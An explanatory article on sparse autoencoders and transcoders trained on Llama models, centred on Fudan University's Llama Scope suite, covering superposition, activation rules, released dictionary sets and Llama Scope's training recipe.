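# Llama Scope and other independently trained sparse dictionaries for Llama models

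## What is a sparse dictionary, and why train one on a Llama model?

A sparse dictionary is a tool for breaking a language model's internal state into parts. As the model processes text, it represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers seldom correspond to anything a person could name. The dictionary is a large set of learned directions in the same space, and it rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something recognisable, such as legal language or the word "every". Groups outside the large AI companies have trained several families of dictionaries on Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models. The main one is Llama Scope, a suite of 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B that a group at Fudan University in Shanghai released in October 2024. The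 nonprofit research group EleutherAI trained others.

### Inside Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion parameters, and Meta released its weights in July 2024. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the model's dimensions. Text enters as tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, and the model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds to it twice. The first addition comes from attention, which uses 32 parallel "heads" to bring in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. It expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336 hidden units, which are the layer's neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down to 4,096.

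Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as follows, here in simplified notation, with $r_l$ for a token's vector on entering layer $l$:

$$r_l^{\text{mid}} = r_l + \text{Attention}_l(r_l), \qquad r_{l+1} = r_l^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(r_l^{\text{mid}})$$

The running vector $r$ is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the attention and MLP outputs so far. Each layer has three natural places to record a vector of 4,096 numbers: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both are added. That makes 96 places across the 32 layers.

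Meta pretrained the base model on about 15 trillion tokens by having it predict the next token. It then trained that model further to follow instructions, which produced the instruct model, and released both. Llama Scope describes the base model.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Looking up what each neuron responds to often fails to explain a language model, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The residual stream has no neurons to look up. Nothing in the architecture singles out its 4,096 coordinate axes, so one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in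 the weights that read from it, and get the same model with entirely different coordinates.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a model to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the model represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

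The pentagon arrangement causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference. Suppose one feature of a regular pentagon is active at strength 1. Projecting the vector on the other four directions gives 0.31 for each of the two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two far ones, although all four features are absent. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the −0.81s, and a small negative offset applied before it removes the 0.31s. If two or three features are active at once, the false signals add up and the filter starts to fail, so the arrangement works only for features that are rare. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a space 4,096 wide could hold many times 4,096 features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the later theory, adds that the nonlinear filter also shrinks the values of the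 features that are present, which is also a problem in training dictionaries, as discussed below.

It is less certain how far this carries over to a model like Llama. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. Bricken and colleagues also showed that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In their example, a single on-off neuron is given four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features. A more direct objection comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who traced subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B to about 200 MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron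 Basis*, roughly as compact an account as Llama Scope's dictionaries gave.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and few of them are active at a time, a program can search for the directions. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input. The hidden layer is much wider than the input, and almost all of it is zero on any given token. For an activation vector $x$,

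$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, the $W$s are learned matrices, the $b$s are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is an activation rule that sets most entries of $f$ to zero. Each hidden unit is called a latent. Its row in the encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, measures how strongly the latent is present, and its column in the decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call latents "features", but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, distinguishes the two terms because a direction that an SAE has learned need not match any concept that the language model uses.

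In the early SAEs $\sigma$ was the ReLU, and training minimised

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with each latent's activation and so pushes latents towards zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Training also has to hold each decoder direction at length 1 (or include the length in the penalty). Otherwise it could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every direction.

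The encoder has to find tens of thousands of unknowns from 4,096 numbers. This is impossible in general, but it becomes possible when nearly all the unknowns are zero, a problem studied in the field of compressed sensing. Bricken and colleagues tried several algorithms stronger than the SAE but preferred the SAE, partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so the two should be about equally able to extract features.

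Take a toy case with activations three numbers wide and a dictionary of four latents:

- A, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- B, with direction (0, 0, 1)
- C, with direction (0.6, 0, −0.8)
- D, with direction (−0.8, 0.6, 0)

Suppose the encoder uses the same four directions, with no offsets, and the activation is $x$ = (3.1, 3.9, 2.0). The encoder's raw scores are 4.98 for A, 2.00 for B, 0.26 for C and −0.14 for D. Latents A and B are enough to rebuild the vector closely: 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.00 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.99, 3.98, 2.00). C has a positive score only because its direction overlaps with the others. Whether it stays active depends on the activation rule.

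| Activation rule | A | B | C | D | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.98 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.052 |
| ReLU with an offset of −0.3 | 4.68 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| TopK with K = 2 | 4.98 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 | 4.98 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |

A plain ReLU lets C through, which reduces sparsity and makes the reconstruction worse. An offset silences C but also takes 0.3 off A and B, and the error grows almost fourfold. The L1 penalty has a similar effect, because it penalizes the strength of the correct latents as well as the false alarms. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness of ReLU dictionaries to this trade-off. Both newer rules address it by separating whether a latent is active from how active it is.

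TopK keeps the K largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adopted it in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) because it fixes the sparsity directly and makes the L1 penalty unnecessary. At equal sparsity, their TopK dictionaries reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones, and the gap widened as the dictionaries grew. The drawback is that K is the same for every token, whether it is a comma or a word central to an argument.

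JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$. A score above $\theta$ passes unchanged and a score below it becomes zero, whatever the other latents do, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The thresholds are hard to train because a small change to one has no effect on almost every token, so the usual training signal is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the average effect of a small change from the scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, their JumpReLU dictionaries reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK ones, and often slightly better. Both methods produced a few latents that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these were harder to interpret.

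Two numbers describe any such dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In the toy case, it is 2 under TopK and 3 under the plain ReLU. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the width of the activation vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, an expansion factor of 8 (written 8x) means 32,768 latents, and 32x means 131,072.

One example of a latent is number 11,750 in the 8x Llama Scope dictionary on the residual stream after layer 10, which has a page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries. The language model GPT-4o mini described this latent as occurrences of the words "each" and "every". It is active on 0.035% of tokens, about one in 2,900.

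Some latents end up never activating. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it doesn't activate over ten million tokens, and they found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead. Dead latents waste computation and make the dictionary effectively smaller than its nominal size. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in OpenAI's largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to model the error left by the live ones.

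### Transcoders, and why every layer counts

An SAE describes a vector at one point in the model but does not explain how the model computed it. Suppose one SAE latent is active before an MLP and another after it. To find how the first affects the second, one has to trace the effect through the MLP's thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the result holds only for the text being analyzed.

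A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that avoids this. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so the reconstruction error becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. One can then put the transcoder in the MLP's place and follow the computation from latent to latent. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of latent $i$ in one layer to latent $j$ in a later layer is a simple product:

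$$f_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the earlier latent and $e_j$ is the encoder direction of the later one. Only $f_i$ depends on the text, because the term in brackets comes from the weights alone. If that term equals 0.5 and the earlier latent is active at 4, the later latent's score rises by 2. The same calculation can score the word fragments in the model's vocabulary. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring fragments included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so we can identify it as a detector of Polish and similar surnames without running any text through the model.

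This kind of tracing needs a dictionary at both ends of each link. If only layer 16 has one, its latents have no latents in other layers to connect to, and the other 31 layers' contributions to the residual stream remain an unlabelled sum. Lieberum and colleagues call a suite of dictionaries on every layer and sublayer essential for circuit analysis, which means finding the internal parts that produce a given behaviour. When they wrote, most dictionaries for modern models covered the residual stream at a single layer.

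### The position in 2024

Only the companies that trained the largest dictionaries of 2024 could run them. In May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a proprietary model of undisclosed size. OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and published its code, a set of dictionaries for the much smaller GPT-2 small, and a viewer for the GPT-4 latents. Even with the full weights of the GPT-4 dictionary, outsiders could have done little, because a dictionary needs activation vectors as input and GPT-4's were not public.

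Training a sparse dictionary took a lot of storage and computing power. An activation vector from Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, so a billion tokens recorded at just one of the 96 places fill about 16 terabytes. Google DeepMind was the exception among the companies because it released an open suite, Gemma Scope, in August 2024, covering every layer of the open-weight models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The project used more than 20% of the computing power that had gone into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Few universities had such resources. Those that trained dictionaries on a smaller scale often repeated each other's work, because two groups interested in the same layer of the same model each had to record the activations and train from scratch unless one of them published the result.

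Llama-3.1-8B was a natural model for researchers to choose if they wanted to share the work of training dictionaries. Its weights were public, so anyone could record its activations and use a dictionary that someone else had trained. It was also capable enough to be worth studying. The instruct version scored 69.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 70.7% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. And it was small enough that training dictionaries for every layer was practical. An 8x dictionary for one place in the model has about 270 million weights. Llama 3.1 70B, the next size up, is twice as wide and has 80 layers, so dictionaries for all its layers at the same expansion factor would need ten times as many weights in total as those for the 8B model.

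## Which dictionaries were released, and by whom?

Most of the independent dictionaries for Llama models came out between July 2024 and August 2025. EleutherAI and OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team that made Llama Scope, produced most of them, and a few individuals added smaller sets. Nearly all are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights, usually with a description called a model card. Some of these cards are detailed, and others are blank.

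### Llama Scope

Llama Scope is the only independent release that covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B at every major site. OpenMOSS trained one dictionary for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths, which makes 256. The model card for OpenMOSS's *Llama Scope* gives each site a code:

- R is the residual stream after the layer's MLP.
- A is the attention output.
- M is the MLP output.
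- TC is a transcoder.

The card labels all 256 dictionaries as SAEs, but 64 of them are transcoders. The full suite has about 21 million latents and 170 billion weights, more than 20 times as many as the language model it was trained on.

Each dictionary's name combines its layer, site and expansion factor, so L15R-8x is the dictionary with 32,768 latents on the residual stream after layer 15. Layer numbering starts at zero, since the files in OpenMOSS's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXR-8x* (where X stands for any layer number) include one for L31R. Layer 15 is therefore the sixteenth layer, though OpenMOSS's card describes its residual stream as the 15th, which could mislead a reader who counts from one.

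OpenMOSS advises against using 32 of the 256 dictionaries, the 32x ones on attention outputs, because many of their latents are inactive. Other researchers saw the same problem in GPT-2 small. OpenMOSS is not certain of the cause but suggests that attention outputs may contain relatively few features, so a wider dictionary would have no more to capture. It gives no such warning about the 8x attention dictionaries.

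### EleutherAI's sets

EleutherAI started earlier but covered less. By early July 2024, it had posted *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, a set of residual-stream dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer's dictionary has its own folder. The layer 28 file is 2.15 GB, or two bytes for each of its roughly 1.07 billion weights.

A second set for the same model, EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, is mostly unfinished. According to its card, only the layer 24 dictionary had completed training on all 8.5 billion tokens of the training text. The other 16 were early checkpoints, copies saved after 7,000 steps. One is for the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), and 15 are for the odd-numbered layers from 1 to 29. EleutherAI wrote that it would update them as training went on. However, it made all its changes to the repository between 12 and 16 July 2024,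 and the file list was the same about ten months later. Finished and unfinished dictionaries load with the same command, so a user who skips the card could easily mistake an unfinished one for a finished one.

For Llama 3.1 8B, EleutherAI released dictionaries only for layers 23 and 29. The *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* repository has two, both trained on MLP outputs. The *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* repository has four, one for the residual stream and one for the MLP output at each layer. These four are the widest independent dictionaries for the model, with 262,144 latents each. EleutherAI trained them with Multi-TopK, a loss that sums the reconstruction errors at more than one K, so that one dictionary works at several sparsity levels.

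### Transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B

Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, so training dictionaries for every layer takes much less compute than for the 8B model. Researchers have used it mainly for transcoders. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool that traces how latents influence one another and the model's output, lists two sets. One has a separate transcoder for each layer. The other is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its name gives its size as 524k latents.

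These two sets are only partly independent of the large companies. Neuronpedia credits the circuit-tracer transcoders to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were research fellows at Anthropic. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the cross-layer set in August 2025 as part of a joint project of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two smaller organisations.

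EleutherAI has also posted SAEs and skip transcoders for the same model, with 131,072 latents per dictionary. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output, so the latents only have to account for what that path misses. The two repositories, *sae-Llama-3.2-1B-131k* and *skip-transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B-131k*, have no model cards, so users have to look elsewhere for the training text and recommended use. A third EleutherAI repository, *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-skip-transcoder*, has a folder for each of the 16 layers but also has no model card.

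### Reasoning and instruct models

All the releases described so far are for base models. In February 2025 OpenMOSS added Llama Scope R1, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. The card for OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* contains only the licence, so the contents have to be inferred from the file names and sizes. The files take up 103 GB in three folders, one for each mixture of web text and mathematical reasoning that OpenMOSS trained on. A dictionary with 32,768 latents takes up about 1.07 GB at 32 bits per weight, so the total is almost exactly the size of 96 dictionaries, or one for each of 32 layers in each of the three mixtures. The set therefore appears to cover every layer, but only at the residual stream and in one width.

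The largest independent set for the instruct model came from Andy Arditi, who was looking for latents related to misaligned behaviour. It covers the residual stream at every fourth layer from 3 to 27, with 131,072 latents per dictionary. Arditi posted it on Hugging Face in May 2025, and Neuronpedia added it that September.

Several smaller releases also exist. Aquinlabs' *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* provides a TopK dictionary for each layer of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with 32 active latents per token, but its card does not identify the training text. seonglae's *SAEs for use with the SAELens library* contains three dictionaries for the same location in Llama 3.1 8B. Two of them appear to have been trained on the same text with different random seeds, which would make them useful for checking whether a second training run finds the same latents. qresearch's *SAEs* collection has single-layer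 dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and for the 8B and 70B models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

Goodfire, a company, has released dictionaries for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They are included here only for comparison. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, first gave outsiders access to the 70B model's features through an online service, and the company posted downloadable weights the following month. According to the card for Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, the company removed "toxic features" before release. Safety researchers, many of whom would want to study these features, can request them.

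### Inventory

Widths in the table are latents per dictionary unless marked otherwise. "HF" stands for Hugging Face.

| Group (kind) | Date | Llama model | Sites | Width | Training text | Licence | Load or browse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMOSS, Llama Scope (university) | Oct 2024 | 3.1 8B base | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder; all 32 layers | 32,768 and 131,072 | SlimPajama | Apache 2.0 | HF, SAELens, Neuronpedia |
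| EleutherAI, 32x (nonprofit) | By July 2024 | 3 8B base | Residual stream, by layer | 131,072 | RedPajama 1T sample | MIT | HF |
| EleutherAI, 32x-v2 | July 2024 | 3 8B base | Residual stream; layer 24 finished, 16 others partly trained | 131,072 | RedPajama v2 | MIT | HF |
| EleutherAI, 32x | 2024 | 3.1 8B base | MLP output, layers 23 and 29 | 131,072 | RedPajama v2 | MIT | HF |
| EleutherAI, 64x | 2024 | 3.1 8B base | Residual stream and MLP output, layers 23 and 29 | 262,144 | RedPajama v2 | MIT | HF, Neuronpedia |
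| EleutherAI, SAEs and skip transcoders | Jan 2025 | 3.2 1B base | MLP | 131,072 | No card | No card | HF |
| Hanna and Piotrowski (Anthropic fellows) | 2025 | 3.2 1B base | Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders | 524k in total (cross-layer) | Not on card | MIT (per-layer set) | HF, circuit-tracer |
| OpenMOSS, Llama Scope R1 (university) | Feb 2025 | R1-distilled 8B | Residual stream | 32,768 | SlimPajama, OpenR1-Math or both | Apache 2.0 | HF, Neuronpedia |
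| Arditi (individual) | May 2025 | 3.1 8B instruct | Residual stream, seven layers | 131,072 | Mostly the Pile, some chat | See repository | HF, Neuronpedia |
| Aquinlabs (small group) | Undated | 3.2 1B instruct | One per layer, 16 layers | 32,768 | Not on card | Llama 3.2 licence applies to the model | HF |
| seonglae (individual) | Undated | 3.1 8B base | Residual stream entering layer 24 | 16,384 | FineWeb, or a set named "faithful-llama3.1-8b" | Not on card | HF, SAELens |
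| Goodfire (**company**) | Jan 2025 | 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B instruct | Layer 19 (8B), layer 50 (70B) | Not on 8B card | LMSYS chat logs (8B) | Llama 3.1 licence (8B) | HF; 70B also on Neuronpedia |

Llama Scope is the only set for the 8B base model that is complete enough for circuit analysis. A partial set can still help with a narrower question, such as whether a concept is detectable at one layer.

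### Loading and browsing the dictionaries

To apply a dictionary, a researcher needs to know exactly where to record activations and have code that applies the right activation rule. Two projects provide much of this information and code.

Decode Research's *SAELens* is an open-source Python library for training and analysing SAEs. Its `SAE.from_pretrained` command downloads a dictionary given a release name and a dictionary name. For L15R-8x, these are `llama_scope_lxr_8x` and `l15r_8x`. EleutherAI's own library has a similar command that takes the repository's name and a location such as `layers.10`.

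Decode Research also runs Neuronpedia, where a latent's page shows the texts that activate it most strongly, usually with a written description. For some dictionaries, visitors can enter their own text to see which latents activate, or steer the model by adding a latent's direction to its activations and see how the output changes.

What Neuronpedia offers varies by release. Its page for *4-llamascope-res-32k* has a full configuration and a text search, while the page for *3-llamascope-res-131k*, a 32x dictionary from the same suite, has no configuration. For EleutherAI's four 64x dictionaries, Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* has pages for individual latents but no way to test new text. Neuronpedia's dates also need some care, since it lists Llama Scope under July 2024, three months before OpenMOSS published its technical report.

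The same dictionary can have different names on different websites. Neuronpedia puts the layer first, then the suite, the location within the layer and the number of latents, so L4R-8x becomes 4-llamascope-res-32k. Its configuration gives the recording location as `blocks.4.hook_resid_post`, the residual stream after layer 4. Some other releases use `resid_pre`, the stream before a layer. The stream entering layer 24 is the same as the one leaving layer 23, so seonglae's "layer 24" dictionaries and Llama Scope's L23R apply to the same vector. Matching the two suites by layer number would compare different places in the model.

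OpenMOSS's card lists the activation rule of the Llama Scope dictionaries as TopK, while Neuronpedia lists it as JumpReLU. Both labels are accurate because the team trained the dictionaries with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU.

The licences in the table cover the dictionaries. Users still have to accept Meta's terms for the Llama model itself, which place conditions on use that MIT and Apache 2.0 do not.

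### Llama Scope 2 is for a Qwen model

OpenMOSS built Llama Scope 2 for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, and despite its name the suite contains no dictionaries for Llama. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. The suite combines transcoders, which break MLP layers into sparse parts, with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which does the same for attention layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe how researchers can use the two together to trace a computation through both kinds of layer.

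The name Llama Scope 2 is easy to misread on Neuronpedia, where its dictionaries have labels such as 0-llamascope-2-lorsa-16k-k64. The "2" is the suite's version, and only the model name beside the label shows that the dictionary is for Qwen. Other developers have moved away from Llama too. By May 2026, the newest SAE releases featured on Neuronpedia were mostly for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models.

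## How is a Llama Scope dictionary trained?

OpenMOSS used one recipe for all 256 Llama Scope dictionaries. It modifies the TopK method of Gao and colleagues by changing how training begins, how active latents are selected, and what form the finished dictionary takes. For each dictionary, a program runs text through Llama-3.1-8B, records the activation vectors at one site, rescales them, and adjusts the dictionary's weights until 50 latents per token can reconstruct them reasonably well. After training, a short algebraic conversion produces the JumpReLU dictionary that users download.

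### Text and activations

The training text comes from SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. A script in OpenMOSS's *Language Model SAEs*, the team's code repository, sets the amount at 800 million tokens (0.13% of the collection) for an 8x dictionary and 1.6 billion (0.26%) for a 32x one. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide to the team's current software, says that switching from one pretraining collection to another often has little effect, though this does not apply to chat logs.

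OpenMOSS cuts each document to 1,024 tokens and runs Llama in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. In this format, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 8 kilobytes instead of 16. The released dictionaries also store their weights in bfloat16, as Neuronpedia's configuration for L4R-8x shows.

The program discards the vectors for the special tokens marking the start and end of each document. Nothing comes before the start token, so it produces the same vector in every document, and in Llama models that vector is usually many times longer than the others. Keeping it would add no information and distort the average length used in a later step. Anyone applying a Llama Scope dictionary should skip the start token too, because training never included it. The program then shuffles the remaining vectors in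 a buffer, so that each batch of 2,048 mixes tokens from many documents.

Activation vectors also differ in length from site to site. After layer 7, for instance, the residual stream has an average length of about 5.9. To put all sites on the same scale, OpenMOSS multiplies every vector at a site by one constant:

$$\tilde{x} = a\,x, \qquad a = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\text{average of } \lVert x \rVert}$$

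Here $D$ is the width of the vector, 4,096, so the average length after scaling is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. At layer 7 the constant $a$ is about 10.8. After scaling, a typical coordinate is about 1 at every site, so OpenMOSS can use the same learning rate and starting weights for all of them.

Gao and colleagues instead normalise each vector separately, subtracting the mean of its coordinates and then scaling it to length 1, which removes any difference in length between tokens. Llama Scope's single constant preserves these differences, so longer vectors count for more in training. If one vector is twice as long as another and the dictionary misses the same fraction of both, the longer one contributes four times as much squared error.

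### Starting weights

OpenMOSS starts the decoder as random directions of length $\sqrt{2/\text{expansion factor}}$, which is 0.5 for an 8x dictionary and 0.25 for a 32x one. Like Gao and colleagues, it then copies the decoder into the encoder, so each latent initially detects the same direction it writes.

The starting length follows from one requirement, that the untrained dictionary should return its own input on average. Take a latent with the random direction $d$. Its score is $d \cdot x$, and if the score is positive, the latent adds $(d \cdot x)\,d$ to the reconstruction. If the score is negative, the latent adds nothing. The opposite direction, $-d$, was equally likely to come up in the random draw, and a latent with that direction would be active in exactly the cases where this one is not. It would also add the same vector, because the two minus signs cancel:

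$$(-d \cdot x)(-d) = (d \cdot x)\,d$$

So on average a latent adds half of $(d \cdot x)\,d$. For random directions of length $c$, the average of $(d \cdot x)\,d$ is $(c^2/D)\,x$, because the squared length $c^2$ spreads evenly over $D$ perpendicular axes. Adding up all $F$ latents gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}] = F \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{c^2}{D}\,x = \frac{F}{D} \cdot \frac{c^2}{2}\,x$$

The ratio $F/D$ is the expansion factor. The right-hand side equals $x$ when $c^2 = 2 / (F/D)$, which is OpenMOSS's formula.

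For any particular random draw, the reconstruction still has some error because each active latent also adds a component perpendicular to $x$, and these components do not cancel completely. Relative to the squared length of $x$, the remaining squared error is about 2 divided by the expansion factor, or 25% for an 8x dictionary and 6% for a 32x one.

The derivation assumes that every latent with a positive score stays active, but training begins by keeping only 4,096 of them. The formula may also not describe every dictionary in the suite, since the settings published with L7R-32x list a starting length of 0.5, which is the formula's value for 8x. OpenMOSS's current software can instead try a range of starting lengths on real activations and keep the one with the lowest initial error.

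### Selecting the active latents

On each token the encoder scores every latent in the usual way, $f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot \tilde{x} + b_i)$, where $e_i$ is the latent's row in the encoder and $b_i$ is its offset. Plain TopK would keep the K largest values of $f_i$. Llama Scope ranks the latents by a different number, the activation multiplied by the length of the decoder direction:

$$s_i = f_i \,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

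A Llama Scope dictionary keeps the 50 latents with the largest $s_i$, the length of the vector $f_i d_i$ that latent $i$ would add to the reconstruction. The reconstruction is the sum of those 50 vectors plus the decoder's offset.

Suppose K is 1 and only two latents have positive scores. Latent P has an activation of 3 and a decoder direction of length 0.5, so it would add a vector of length 1.5. Latent Q has an activation of 2 and a decoder direction of length 1, so it would add a vector of length 2. Plain TopK keeps P because its activation is larger, while Llama Scope keeps Q because it would add the longer vector. If the two directions are perpendicular and the activation vector is exactly the sum of the two contributions, the squared error is 4 if P is kept and 2.25 if Q is kept.

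The difference arises because OpenMOSS lets the decoder directions change length during training, which makes the size of an activation partly arbitrary. Doubling a latent's encoder weights and halving the length of its decoder direction leaves its contribution the same, but would move it up the ranking under plain TopK. Multiplying the activation by the decoder length removes this effect. The other common solution is to hold every decoder direction at length 1, which makes the two rules equivalent.

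The training loss is just the squared error $\lVert \tilde{x} - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, with no sparsity penalty.

OpenMOSS compared its selection rule with a plain TopK baseline. Explained variance (EV), the share of the variation in the activations that a dictionary reconstructs, was at least 0.05 higher with the rule. OpenMOSS suspected a bug in its baseline, so this large gain from a small change is unproven.

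There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about a gap that large. In any dictionary trained with the new rule, each decoder direction can be rescaled to length 1 and the latent's activation scaled to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same, and both rules then rank the latents identically. Plain TopK can therefore represent every dictionary that the new rule can produce. If the new rule does lead to better dictionaries, it must be because training finds them more easily. That is possible, but showing it would require a comparison with a working baseline.

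### Annealing K

Training begins with K at 4,096, the width of the activation vector, and lowers it to 50 over the first 10% of training steps. OpenMOSS calls this K-annealing. The table shows how this applies to the two dictionary widths, using the batch size and token counts in the team's script.

| | 8x | 32x |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Training tokens | 800 million | 1.6 billion |
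| Training steps (batches of 2,048 tokens) | 390,625 | 781,250 |
| Steps during which K falls | about 39,000 | about 78,000 |
| Share of latents active per token at K = 4,096 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Share of latents active per token at K = 50 | 0.15% | 0.04% |

If K falls linearly, the default in OpenMOSS's current software, an 8x dictionary loses one active latent about every ten steps. The software can also lower K exponentially, and can hold K at its starting value for a while before lowering it.

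The starting weights suggest why annealing K should help. With random directions, about 16,000 latents in an 8x dictionary have positive scores on any token, and together they reconstruct the input on average. The 4,096 largest account for about 72% of that reconstruction, and the 50 largest for only about 3%. A run that began with K at 50 would therefore start with a reconstruction close to zero and have to build it up from very few latents at a time.

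Annealing also affects which latents get trained. Only selected latents influence the reconstruction, so a latent that is never selected gets no training signal and may stay inactive for the rest of the run. With K at 4,096, the average latent in an 8x dictionary is active on one token in eight, so nearly all latents get some training before the selection becomes strict.

In OpenMOSS's own comparison, the loss fell faster with annealing, but a run without it eventually reached the same loss. Annealing therefore mainly helps reach a given quality sooner, which matters to a group training 256 dictionaries on a limited budget, and the comparison gives no reason to think it makes the finished dictionaries reconstruct activations better.

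### Learning rate and training length

The script sets the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to 0.0008 for both widths. OpenMOSS's standard schedule raises the rate gradually during a warm-up and then holds it constant, at least in the repository's example for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model from EleutherAI. If the gradient, the vector of proposed changes to all the weights, is longer than 0.001, the script shrinks it to that length. With an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each change by the recent size of the gradient, such a low limit does not slow training much. It mainly stops a few unusual batches from making very large changes.

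In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the largest learning rate at which training still converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{F}$, where $F$ is the number of latents. By this rule, the 32x dictionaries should use half the learning rate of the 8x dictionaries because they have four times as many latents, but OpenMOSS used the same rate for both. The script also contains settings for a 128x dictionary, a width that the suite does not include. Its learning rate is 0.0002, a quarter of the 8x rate, which matches the rule for sixteen times as many latents.

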